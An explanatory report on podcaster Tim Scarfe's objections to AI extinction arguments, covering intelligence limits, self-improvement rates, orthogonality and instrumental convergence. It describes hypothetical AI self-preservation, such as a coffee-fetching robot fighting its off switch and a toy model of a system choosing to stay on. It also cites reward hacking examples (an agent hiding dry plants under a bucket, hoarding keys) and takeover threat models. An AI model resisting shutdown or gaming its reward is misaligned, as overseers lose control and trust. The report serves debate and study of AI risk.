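# Tim Scarfe's objections to arguments that AI will cause human extinction

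## Tim Scarfe, his podcast and the argument he questions

Tim Scarfe is a computer scientist who runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence. Since 2020 he has interviewed people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, people who think that expectation is confused, and many researchers who aren't involved in the dispute. He has also questioned the usual argument for extinction himself. He doubts that intelligence can grow without limit and that an AI system could rapidly improve itself. He also questions whether intelligence and goals are as independent as the argument requires, and whether machines will have goals of their own at all.

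Scarfe has a PhD, and his published research is in applied machine learning. *Segmentation of electronic dance music* (Scarfe, Koolen and Kalnishkan, 2014), from Royal Holloway, University of London, presents an algorithm that finds where one song gives way to the next in a DJ's mix. Good DJs hide these transitions, so even listeners find them hard to locate. Given the number of tracks, the algorithm tries to place the boundaries where a human expert would. *A long-range self-similarity approach to segmenting DJ mixed music streams*, by the same three researchers, addresses the problem with a method that needs no labelled examples. Neither paper concerns AI safety or gives Scarfe special authority on extinction, so his objections have to be judged on their merits.

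Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) began on 24 April 2020 as a joint project of three YouTubers: Scarfe, whose own channel was Machine Learning Dojo; Connor Shorten of Henry AI Labs; and Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining new research papers. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT and later became Scarfe's main co-host, was one of four guests on the first episode. They discussed POET, an algorithm that invents and solves its own training problems with no fixed end point, an idea Scarfe kept returning to. That September he, Duggar and an occasional panellist, Alex Stenlake, discussed a chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, in which the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley and his co-author Joel Lehman argue that fixing on an ambitious objective often prevents people from reaching it. Stanley was a guest in 2022. The programme thus showed a suspicion of explicit goals from its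 first episode, six months before its first long discussion of AI alignment.

The line-up changed over the years, so "we" in the show's notes can refer to different people. In an early notice, Machine Learning Street Talk named Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as its managers and promised "quite a technical podcast" built around interviews with paper authors. By mid-2022 Scarfe and Duggar ran it and Kilcher appeared regularly. The current notice lists Scarfe alone as running it, with Duggar as a regular.

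Episodes are long, often two hours or more in the early years, and Scarfe sometimes opens with a monologue. The chapter list for the 2022 Stanley episode labels about the first thirteen minutes "Tim Intro". The podcast has since expanded to cover protein folding, chip design and philosophy of mind, and sponsors now pay for some of its content. In July 2026 Scarfe interviewed three researchers from Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for hidden goals. Machine Learning Street Talk made that episode in partnership with the lab and stated that it had kept full editorial control. The podcast was still publishing in November 2026.

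### The argument for extinction

The argument that Scarfe questions has no single official text, but most versions share the same five steps. The third and fourth come mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed them between 2008 and 2012.

1. AI can far exceed humans. The end point is superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
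2. It may get there quickly. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability when AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds the next.
3. Its goals need not be ours. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a final goal being something an agent wants for its own sake. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.
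4. Most goals reward survival and resources. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring money, computing power or influence.
5. So the default outcome is disaster. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A person's P(doom) is the probability that he or she gives to AI causing extinction or something comparably bad.

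The fourth link is the least intuitive. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who has argued for the whole chain on MLST, illustrated it in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* with a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot goes through the wall and over the cat because that is the fastest route. When its owner reaches for the off switch, it fights back, "not because it's conscious or it has a will to live", Leahy said, but because it cannot fetch coffee if it is off.

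It is hard to deny the claim in Leahy's story that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The story's other claim, that a capable machine will act on that fact, requires the machine to understand what the switch does and to pursue the coffee single-mindedly, with no competing goal of obeying its owner. Leahy stipulates the single-mindedness, and much of the later disagreement is about whether real systems will have it.

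There is another gap between links 3 and 5. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. A very intelligent system could want something terrible or something kind, and the thesis gives no reason to expect one over the other. To conclude that disaster happens "by default", a proponent has to add that the ways people actually build AI systems do not reliably give them the intended goals. That is partly an empirical claim about training methods, so experiments can provide evidence about it in a way that they cannot for orthogonality.

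Scarfe's doubts concern different links in the argument and would weaken it by different amounts. His doubt about unlimited intelligence concerns link 1. If he is right, the system described in the strongest versions of the argument could not exist, but a system would need only a large enough lead in intelligence over the people trying to control it to be dangerous. His doubt about rapid self-improvement affects only link 2. Slower improvement could still produce an equally capable system, but people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes.

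Scarfe's doubts about goals are more fundamental. At link 3, he questions whether a system's goals are really independent of its intelligence. He also questions whether machines will have agency, the capacity to act on one's own goals. This doubt threatens link 4 most directly, because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents and doesn't apply to other systems. It affects link 3 too, since a system with no goals of its own can't have the wrong final goal, though a person with such a goal could still use it to do great harm. Scarfe also complains that people who make the argument offer too little evidence for it. That complaint applies to link 5 and to any P(doom) estimate.

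### Connor Leahy's visits in November 2020

Scarfe, Duggar and Stenlake touched on the argument on 22 September 2020, when they spent about eight minutes of an episode about the theory of computation discussing the intelligence explosion and a proposed IQ measure for AI. The podcast covered the full argument on 1 November, when Scarfe, Kilcher and Stenlake interviewed Leahy, then a machine-learning engineer at the company Aleph Alpha and the founder of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models.

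The episode was *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. According to the episode description, Leahy believed that alignment is "philosophy with a deadline", that AI "will go wrong by default" and that an intelligence explosion was near. Those are links 2 and 5 in their strongest form. The chapter list also covers the rest of the chain, but unevenly. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence share a chapter of just over two minutes. The next chapter, on utility functions and the stop-button problem (how to build a machine that will not resist being switched off), runs for nine minutes. The intelligence explosion takes up the last seven minutes of the conversation, which lasts two hours and five minutes.

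Three days later MLST released an interview with Walid Saba, a language researcher who thinks that learning from data will never produce understanding. Leahy returned on 8 November, this time with Scarfe, Kilcher and Duggar, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020). Despite the title, the chapter list of #029 has little on alignment. Quantitative trading and the predictability of markets take up more than twenty minutes, and GPT-3 and writing prompts for it take up about another half hour. The closest topics to the extinction argument are wireheading, which gets a chapter of under ninety seconds, and then utilitarian philosophy and "what does good look like", which get about eight minutes. In wireheading, a system seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

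#029 also covered GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, which made the argument feel less remote. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. In June, Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten had devoted an episode to whether it was reasoning or memorising. By November, a chapter of #029 was headed "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". It is unclear from the heading whose minds had changed, or in which direction. By then Shorten had left the panel and Duggar had joined it, and Leahy was the fourth participant.

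Leahy returned at the end of November for a longer session on GPT-3, and in December he joined Scarfe and Duggar for their interview with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Two years later, when he was running the alignment company Conjecture, Leahy recorded a conversation with MLST that took up the orthogonality thesis again. Scarfe therefore heard the argument directly from Leahy.

### Which views are Scarfe's

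On 20 December 2020, seven weeks after Leahy's first appearance, the guest was Eray Özkural, an AGI researcher who rejects nearly everything Leahy had said. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, Özkural regards the views of Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a form of "neoludditism" that captures research money through "doomsday fear-mongering". He is also sceptical of the intelligence explosion. Whoever wrote the summary was paraphrasing Özkural, so these phrases don't prove that Scarfe scorns AI doom, even though they appear on his show's own page. Scarfe was on the panel for both interviews, and a host who wants a good conversation will put opposing arguments to each guest, sometimes more forcefully than he believes them.

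Most of the descriptions are unsigned, so it is often unclear whose opinions they contain. A few identify their writer, such as the notes to a 2022 episode on linguistics, which list "myself, Dr. Tim Scarfe" among the panel. But one from April 2022 describes a finding that language models reason better about numbers that appear often in their training data, and adds that this was "something which OpenAI should have done in the first place". That sounds like Scarfe, but Duggar could also have written it.

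The hardest case is a disclaimer attached to MLST's *Connor Leahy*, a set of behind-the-scenes interviews from the day Leahy debated Beff Jezos. Jezos is the pseudonymous champion of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The disclaimer endorses neither e/acc nor "AGI agential existential risk", and adds that "the hosts of MLST" consider both views "quite extreme". This is the closest the show's notes come to a collective verdict on the extinction argument, but it is unsigned and attributed to the hosts as a group. The odd word "agential" may also limit it to scenarios in which an AI system acts on its own goals, excluding other routes to catastrophe. The disclaimer is good evidence of how MLST wished to present itself, but suggestive at best about what Scarfe believes.

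Duggar also has his own views and sometimes hosts alone. In a 2026 episode he spent roughly eighty minutes arguing against Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and believes governments can still rein in dangerous technology. A listener could easily mistake Duggar's scepticism for MLST's position, and therefore for Scarfe's. It is safer to rely on occasions when each man speaks for himself, such as Scarfe's commentary on the 2023 Munk Debate about AI risk and Duggar's debate on doom.

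Even transcribed speech is not fully reliable. Thompson (2023), in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, archived a machine-made transcript of the first Leahy episode and put its accuracy at above 90%. That could still leave nearly one word in ten wrong, and in a four-way conversation a dropped "not" or a misplaced speaker label can reverse a speaker's apparent position.

This report attributes a view to Scarfe only if he says or writes it himself. A question he puts to a guest doesn't count unless he goes on to adopt the idea behind it. Unsigned episode descriptions are treated as the show's account, and claims made by Duggar or a guest are attributed only to them. Very little from November 2020 meets this standard. The descriptions of the two Leahy episodes give the topics and, for the first, Leahy's position, but no objections from Scarfe.

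## Doubts about unlimited intelligence and rapid self-improvement

Someone who doubts the first two links of the extinction argument may be claiming that intelligence has a ceiling, beyond which no system can get smarter. Or they may be claiming that self-improvement is slow because each gain makes the next one harder to find, so capability would rise slowly over decades even if there were no ceiling.

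A simple model, which is this report's own and isn't used by Scarfe or his guests, shows why the two claims need separate answers. Suppose the capability I of AI systems that do AI research starts at 1 and grows as dI/dt = c·I^r, with c = 1 per year. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects the rate of progress. To progress twice as fast, a system has to become four times as capable if r = 0.5, twice as capable if r = 1, and about 1.4 times as capable if r = 2.

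| Assumption | After 1 year | After 4 years | Time to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, no ceiling | 2.25 | 9 | about 12 years |
| r = 1, no ceiling | 2.7 | about 55 | 3.9 years |
| r = 2, no ceiling | infinite | – | just under 1 year |
| r = 2, ceiling at 100 | about 28 | about 100 | just over 1 year |

The last row multiplies the growth rate by (1 − I/100), so growth stops at 100. Without that term, r = 2 gives I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after exactly one year. This is physically impossible, so there must be some limit. But a ceiling at 100 causes little delay, and capability still reaches 50 in just over a year. With r = 0.5 and no ceiling, reaching 50 takes twelve years. For any r above 1, capability without a ceiling becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years when r = 1.1. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore largely about the value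 of r and when bottlenecks start to limit growth. Bottlenecks are inputs that better thinking cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments.

### Scarfe's own words

Scarfe's clearest statement on either claim is in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), an essay he wrote with Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham. It discusses a ranking of AI creativity by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that runs from interpolation to extrapolation to invention. According to an abstract headed *Why creativity cannot be interpolated*, apparently for the same essay, large language models are coherent as long as they keep to one point of view, but they have no direction of their own, so a person has to anchor their output before it adds up to a single perspective.

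If that is right, a language model left alone to improve language models would soon run out of new directions, and continued self-improvement would need a person's involvement. This is a reason to expect slow progress, at least from this kind of system, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on intelligence. The abstract leaves "the door open" to any system, biological or artificial, that can build on its own history of discoveries as a lineage of organisms does.

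The same worry came up on 13 March 2026, when Scarfe interviewed Robert Lange of the company Sakana AI. Lange works on Shinka Evolve, a program in which language models propose changes to code and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the useful ones. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, his main point is that existing systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve can optimise the solution to a fixed problem, but a human has to give them the right problem. Shinka Evolve is meant to invent the problems too, an idea that comes partly from POET, the subject of the podcast's first episode.

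The notes also contain the complaint that when language models run autonomously, "nothing interesting happens". Lange answered that evolution doesn't need to extrapolate, because it can make a lot of progress by recombining useful stepping stones. The complaint fits Scarfe's essay well but is unattributed. The notes do attribute to "Tim" a thought experiment about alien mathematical artefacts that no human could have conceived, which someone convinced that intelligence peaks near the human level would have little reason to propose.

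Scarfe gave his views more directly in an interview of 4 May 2026 with Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Scarfe calls himself "a huge fan of François Chollet", the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles. (The automatic transcript on another site attributes that line to Barnes, but the sentences that follow are clearly Scarfe's.) Scarfe said that when Chollet replaced the first set of puzzles with a second, the scores of language models "crashed to basically 0%". He concluded that the models are very good at finding patterns in many examples but collapse when the task changes. He added that models had mastered the second set about eight months later.

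The recovery over those eight months is evidence against treating the crash as a limit on what models can do. Barnes said such crashes and recoveries should be expected, because a designer who picks puzzles because current models fail at them is picking outliers, and later models will probably improve sharply on them. Scarfe had said that people want models to reason as they think humans do, step by step and for the right reasons. Rein replied that it wasn't obvious to him that a model must do so to have a significant impact. Scarfe then worried that a system might use shortcuts to produce right answers without really "doing the thing". Rein shared that concern and suggested measuring how well systems handle novel situations.

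The last eight minutes of Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating* (2026) were about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to a summary of the interview, Barnes set out a plausible series of steps to autonomous self-improvement within a few years. The summary includes no rebuttal from Scarfe.

### Özkural in 2020 and Miles in 2023

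Scarfe had been hearing both claims from guests for years. Özkural rejects the intelligence explosion and considers runaway growth from AGI a fantasy, but he seems to expect AGI itself. He founded Celestial Intellect Cybernetics, and Machine Learning Street Talk's *AGI, Simulations & Safety* (2020), episode #034, includes twelve minutes on Omega, his proposed design for general AI.

The episode spends less time on the intelligence explosion than its reputation as an attack on predictions of AI doom would suggest. It spends sixteen minutes on whether we live in a simulation, but under two on "Intelligence Explosion Ethics" and four on "Infinity Point Hypothesis". The latter title probably refers to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, who in 1985 described how AI research could accelerate towards infinity at a finite date. This is the r = 2 case in the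 table. The episode's description gives neither Özkural's reasons nor any reply from Scarfe.

Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety and holds the opposing view, appeared with Scarfe and Duggar on Machine Learning Street Talk's *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (21 May 2023). The episode has two segments on limits to intelligence. "Limits of AI Capabilities and Physics" starts in the eighteenth minute and lasts just under six minutes, and "Cognitive horizon and limits of human intelligence" comes much later and lasts four and a half. The segment titles do not show which of the two hosts, if either, argued for a limit, so they are not evidence of Scarfe's view.

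Physics limits computation because signals cannot travel faster than light and erasing information uses energy. But brains are nowhere near those limits. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a nerve impulse travels at little over 100 metres a second, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. A brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. The limits of human thought are therefore poor evidence about the limits of thought in general.

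### Chollet's case that intelligence is not in the brain alone

Chollet made a better argument for a limit on intelligence in his 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The argument starts from what intelligence is and has three parts.

The first objection is that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings. A brain is one component of a system that also includes senses, limbs and an environment full of particular problems. Chollet, for example, doubts that a human brain put into the body of an octopus would survive for long. On this account, intelligence is always skill at some range of problems, and making the brain bigger without changing the rest of the system soon stops helping.

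The second part is culture. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions that no individual invented. People with extremely high IQs seldom have extremely great achievements, and a potential physicist born ten thousand years ago would have had no physics to do. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution to AI, makes a similar argument. Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes are only distantly related, yet they seem to have converged on similar limits. Humans appear to have passed these limits, which Henrich attributes in large part to learning from one another.

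The last part of the argument is about speed. Chollet argues that science is already a self-improving system, because its results include better instruments and methods for doing science. Yet he says its progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of people and the amount of money in science have grown exponentially. Discoveries get harder, and larger groups spend more of their time coordinating. In terms of the model above, he is claiming that bottlenecks keep r low.

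The argument about bodies is weaker against software than against animals, since a program can gain new senses and tools when someone connects it to a camera, a laboratory robot or the internet. The argument about culture may favour rapid progress, because language models learn from an enormous share of what people have written. They therefore start with much of the cultural knowledge that the isolated genius lacks, and what one copy learns can be passed to the others. The argument about science is harder to dismiss, but it rests on a world in which every new researcher takes twenty-odd years to raise and educate.

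In the May 2026 interview, Scarfe endorses Chollet's test and Chollet's idea of a gap between human and machine intelligence, but that isn't the same as endorsing the 2017 case against an intelligence explosion. His essay with Budd is closer to that case, since its claim that language models have no trajectory of their own resembles Chollet's point that thinking depends on a history and a setting.

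### Computational irreducibility

A second argument for a limit on intelligence would apply to any mind, whatever its body. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result with less effort than running it step by step. His standard example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule can be written on one line, but from a single black cell it produces a pattern that looks random, and the obvious way to find a cell's colour at step one million is to compute all the steps before it.

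If much of the world is like this, a superintelligence could not predict an economy, a war or the results of its own experiments by reasoning alone, and would have to wait and see what happened. This would limit how much foresight intelligence can provide. It would also slow self-improvement, because a system designing its successor might have to train and run the successor to learn how well it works.

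The argument is weaker than it seems, because irreducibility rules out shortcuts to an exact answer for some processes but often leaves useful approximations. For example, the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though nobody can track every molecule. A machine also doesn't have to predict everything to beat a human opponent who faces the same limit and thinks more slowly. The argument also gives a reason to worry, because if the only way to learn what an advanced AI system will do is to run it, nobody can establish beforehand that it is safe.

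Scarfe's podcast published a four-hour conversation between Yudkowsky and Wolfram in November 2024, but Scarfe's own essay makes a different objection. It concerns something that language models lack, whereas computational irreducibility would limit any possible mind.

### A large lead is enough

The main reply to every ceiling argument is still that a large enough lead over people is dangerous in itself. A chess program beats every human player even though it cannot calculate to the end of the game. If people stay at 1 in the model and a system becomes uncontrollable at 10, a ceiling at 100 makes no difference. The ceiling would have to be below 10 to help.

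Someone who relies on a ceiling therefore has to show that it is low. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, uses "ample headroom" for the opposite assumption, that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually every domain while obeying the laws of physics. The essay distinguishes raw cognitive ability from the power it confers, and the reply is weakest on this point because nobody knows how big a lead in ability would be enough. Winning at chess involves only a board of 64 squares, whereas taking over the world also requires factories, money and cooperation, which extra intelligence may secure slowly. Chollet's argument is most useful here as a reason to think that the dangerous lead is larger than the chess example suggests, though it doesn't show that a machine could never have it.

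### Is self-improvement slow?

The claim about speed can now be tested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

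Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

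This counts against a flat claim that AI cannot speed up AI research. It also surprised some people who take the extinction argument seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The assessment found two years of progress compressed into one, which is still far from an explosion. By contrast, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". That is compatible with the view in Scarfe's essay that a human has to supply direction, at least for now.

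One doubling is also not enough to determine r. Suppose the benchmark index works like a logarithm of capability, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line could mean that r is above 1 and the slope will keep rising. It could also mean that Anthropic's engineers made a one-time switch to good coding agents, which raised c but not r, in which case the line will stay straight at its new slope. More years of data would distinguish the two. METR's researchers saw further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, including details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust.

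In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to infer what the doubling implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Growth in compute did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure, perhaps by a factor of two to three. That progress depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and one can partly make up for the other, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she raises her estimate to about 10, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12.

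Cotra fears that this gain will compound, and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A sceptic could reply that, by the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. Further progress depends on how far one input can replace another. In a LessWrong discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a commenter considers the strictest case, in which nothing can substitute for work other than coding. If researchers spend half their time on that work, even instant, free coding could at most double their output. More labour always helps somewhat under Cotra's assumptions, but in the strictest case it stops helping once another input runs short.

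Faster progress also does not necessarily mean present danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Growth without a single runaway mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas share Chollet's emphasis on culture but are less sceptical about growth. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they call the picture of one titanic mind bootstrapping itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, including language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand the economy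 that the accounts made possible. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. Agüera y Arcas has appeared on Scarfe's podcast twice since October 2025.

Their evidence from current AI concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce what looks like an argument among several voices that question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models rewarded only for right answers also increasingly adopt the style without being told to.

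The finding supports the idea that good reasoning is social in form. It is weaker support for the idea that power will be spread out, because all the voices belong to one model, which one company can own and run. Copies of a single system may also share its flaws and any goals it has, so a society of a million copies could act much like the single mind that the paper rejects.

Evans and colleagues don't estimate the speed of growth or claim that it will be slow. They assume that intelligence will become "radically more powerful" and worry about whether institutions will keep up. They want AI systems with different built-in values to audit one another, much as branches of government do, with people in some of the roles. This proposal would take time to build and test, so its prospects depend on the same unknown r.

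## Doubts about machine goals: orthogonality, instrumental convergence and agency

The extinction argument requires AI systems to have goals that bring them into conflict with people, however fast the systems improve. Scarfe's most fundamental doubts are about this assumption.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible, so on its own it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. Similarly, at least two novelists have written whole books without the letter e, but that tells us very little about how likely future novels are to omit it.

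A proponent could move from "possible" to "likely" by assuming that the goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument but thinks it is fair to doubt, because a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random. Gallow also thinks it fair to ask why an intelligent system must want anything, since most technology does its job without desires.

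The premise can instead be about how training goes wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects some standard examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The first agent's reward measured the wrong thing, while the second agent learned a goal that had only correlated with the intended one during training.

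Thorstad, a critic of the risk argument, points out that these are very simple systems making small mistakes. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or so much weight to something else that disempowerment no longer mattered. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

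This test is weaker than it looks because a chat reply mostly shows that a system understands morality, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a system can understand morality perfectly and not care about it. Thorstad's point about scale is better, since putting a bucket over someone's head is far less harmful than ending humanity.

Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, attacked the random-draw premise on Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, in November 2024. The podcast's notes report her criticism of "counting arguments", which hold that bad goals are likely because there are so many more of them than good ones. Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued earlier that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. Far more functions fit only the training examples than fit both those and new ones, yet trained networks often do well on new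 examples. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions of each kind is weak evidence of which kind it will produce. Whether training favours safe goals still has to be investigated. The notes call Belrose's case "fascinating", but they are unsigned, so the praise can't be credited to Scarfe.

### Leahy and Miles on goals

Scarfe's podcast discussed the orthogonality thesis with two of its defenders within a few months. One of them, Connor Leahy, recorded Machine Learning Street Talk's *AVOIDING AGI APOCALYPSE* (2023) in December 2022, and the episode came out the following April. Its notes list orthogonality as a topic and report Leahy's call for "dehumanizing our thinking" to avoid anthropomorphic biases. The thesis is often defended this way, on the grounds that someone who expects a superintelligence to realise that paperclips are pointless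 may be imagining it as a clever person.

The same advice can be used against Leahy, because ambition and the will to survive are human traits too. His coffee-fetching robot from the Open Source Initiative interview shows how he would answer, since the robot resists being switched off even though it has no will to live. Its goal also comes from its owner. The argument therefore doesn't require agency in the strict sense of acting on goals that originate in the system, because single-minded pursuit of an assigned goal would be enough.

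The Machine Learning Street Talk episode with Robert Miles in May 2023 covered orthogonality and goal preservation in a little over two minutes, then anthropomorphic language in under a minute and "Maintaining Variety and Open-ended Existence" in three minutes. Open-endedness is one of Scarfe's favourite subjects, but Duggar was also on the panel and may have raised it. The notes for these two episodes show Scarfe's interest in the question but record no objection from him.

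In his videos, Miles defends orthogonality with David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". He argues that intelligence helps a system discover facts, but that facts alone can't determine what it should want. To explain why a system would preserve its goals, he imagines offering a parent a pill that would make them happy to kill their children. The parent refuses, however happy they would be afterwards, because they judge the future by what they care about now.

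### Stanley, Dennett and active inference

Kenneth Stanley's work is the clearest influence on Scarfe's suspicion of goals. Stanley and Joel Lehman tested simulated robots in a maze with a tempting dead end. Robots evolved to get close to the exit solved the maze in three of 40 runs, while robots evolved only to do something new solved it in 39. Stanley concludes that ambitious objectives are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often don't resemble them.

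Scarfe accepts at least part of this. The January 2021 Machine Learning Street Talk episode with Stanley has a four-minute chapter on how "Tim applies these ideas to his life and why he runs MLST". That chapter is about careers and podcasts, but applied to AI, the ideas would imply that a machine devoted to paperclips would be bad at the kind of discovery that could make it superintelligent. Neither the chapter title nor the description attributes that conclusion to Scarfe.

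That conclusion would be shaky anyway. A machine with a fixed final goal can explore as a means to it, and the Stanley episode has a chapter on whether the idea is just about dividing resources between exploring and exploiting. A machine that collects stepping stones without a known use for them also has a reason to keep its options open, which usually means staying switched on.

Daniel Dennett, whom MLST interviewed in June 2023 for the special edition *Counterfeit People*, held that goals are partly a matter of interpretation. In his view, when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, we are adopting the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the prediction works reliably, he argued, there is no deeper fact about whether the program really wants anything.

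That view is Dennett's, and interviewing him doesn't commit Scarfe to it. Even on this view, operators have a practical problem if the best way to predict their system is to assume that it wants to stay on, whether or not the wanting is "real". Dennett's account undermines both confident claims about what machines secretly want and the reply that they can't want anything.

Active inference comes from neuroscience, and its main architect is Karl Friston. Reinforcement learning describes an agent as maximising reward. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* instead describes an agent as minimising the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the states the agent expects to bring about and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would remain about the state of the world after making its observations. Such an agent gathers information without needing a separate reward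 for curiosity.

Lancelot Da Costa, a mathematician who works with Friston, told Scarfe in November 2023 that such agents would be easier to explain and safer than black-box systems, according to Machine Learning Street Talk. Readable preferences would help people notice a bad goal, but wouldn't stop anyone from building an agent with one.

Active inference also supports a more demanding idea of agency. Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (2024), an interview with Friston and Riddhi Pitliya, attributes agency to all living systems. A chatbot has no body to keep alive, so it may not qualify. But in Friston's theory an organism acts to stay within the conditions in which it can exist, so self-preservation is part of the theory. A machine that did qualify would be more worrying in this respect than Leahy's robot, which would avoid being switched off only so that it could get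 the coffee.

Another guest, Jeff Beck, told Scarfe in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* that agents differ from objects in degree. He described an agent as a very sophisticated object whose internal states represent things over long periods. Scarfe replied "Yeah", which may only have been a prompt to continue.

Scarfe's own essay with Jeremy Budd is firmer evidence. In it, they argue that language models have no direction of their own and need a person to supply one. This is a doubt about agency in the strict sense, and it doesn't address goals that people assign. Companies now give AI agents tasks that take hours or days, and an agent can pursue such a task without having chosen it.

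### Counting outcomes

A small example shows how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. Suppose a system can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between B, C and D. Nobody knows which outcome it prefers. If all four are equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that it has to stay on to get the one it wants. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100.

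The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the system stays on |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D are equally likely to be the favourite | 75% |
| Training makes A the favourite nine times in ten | 10% |
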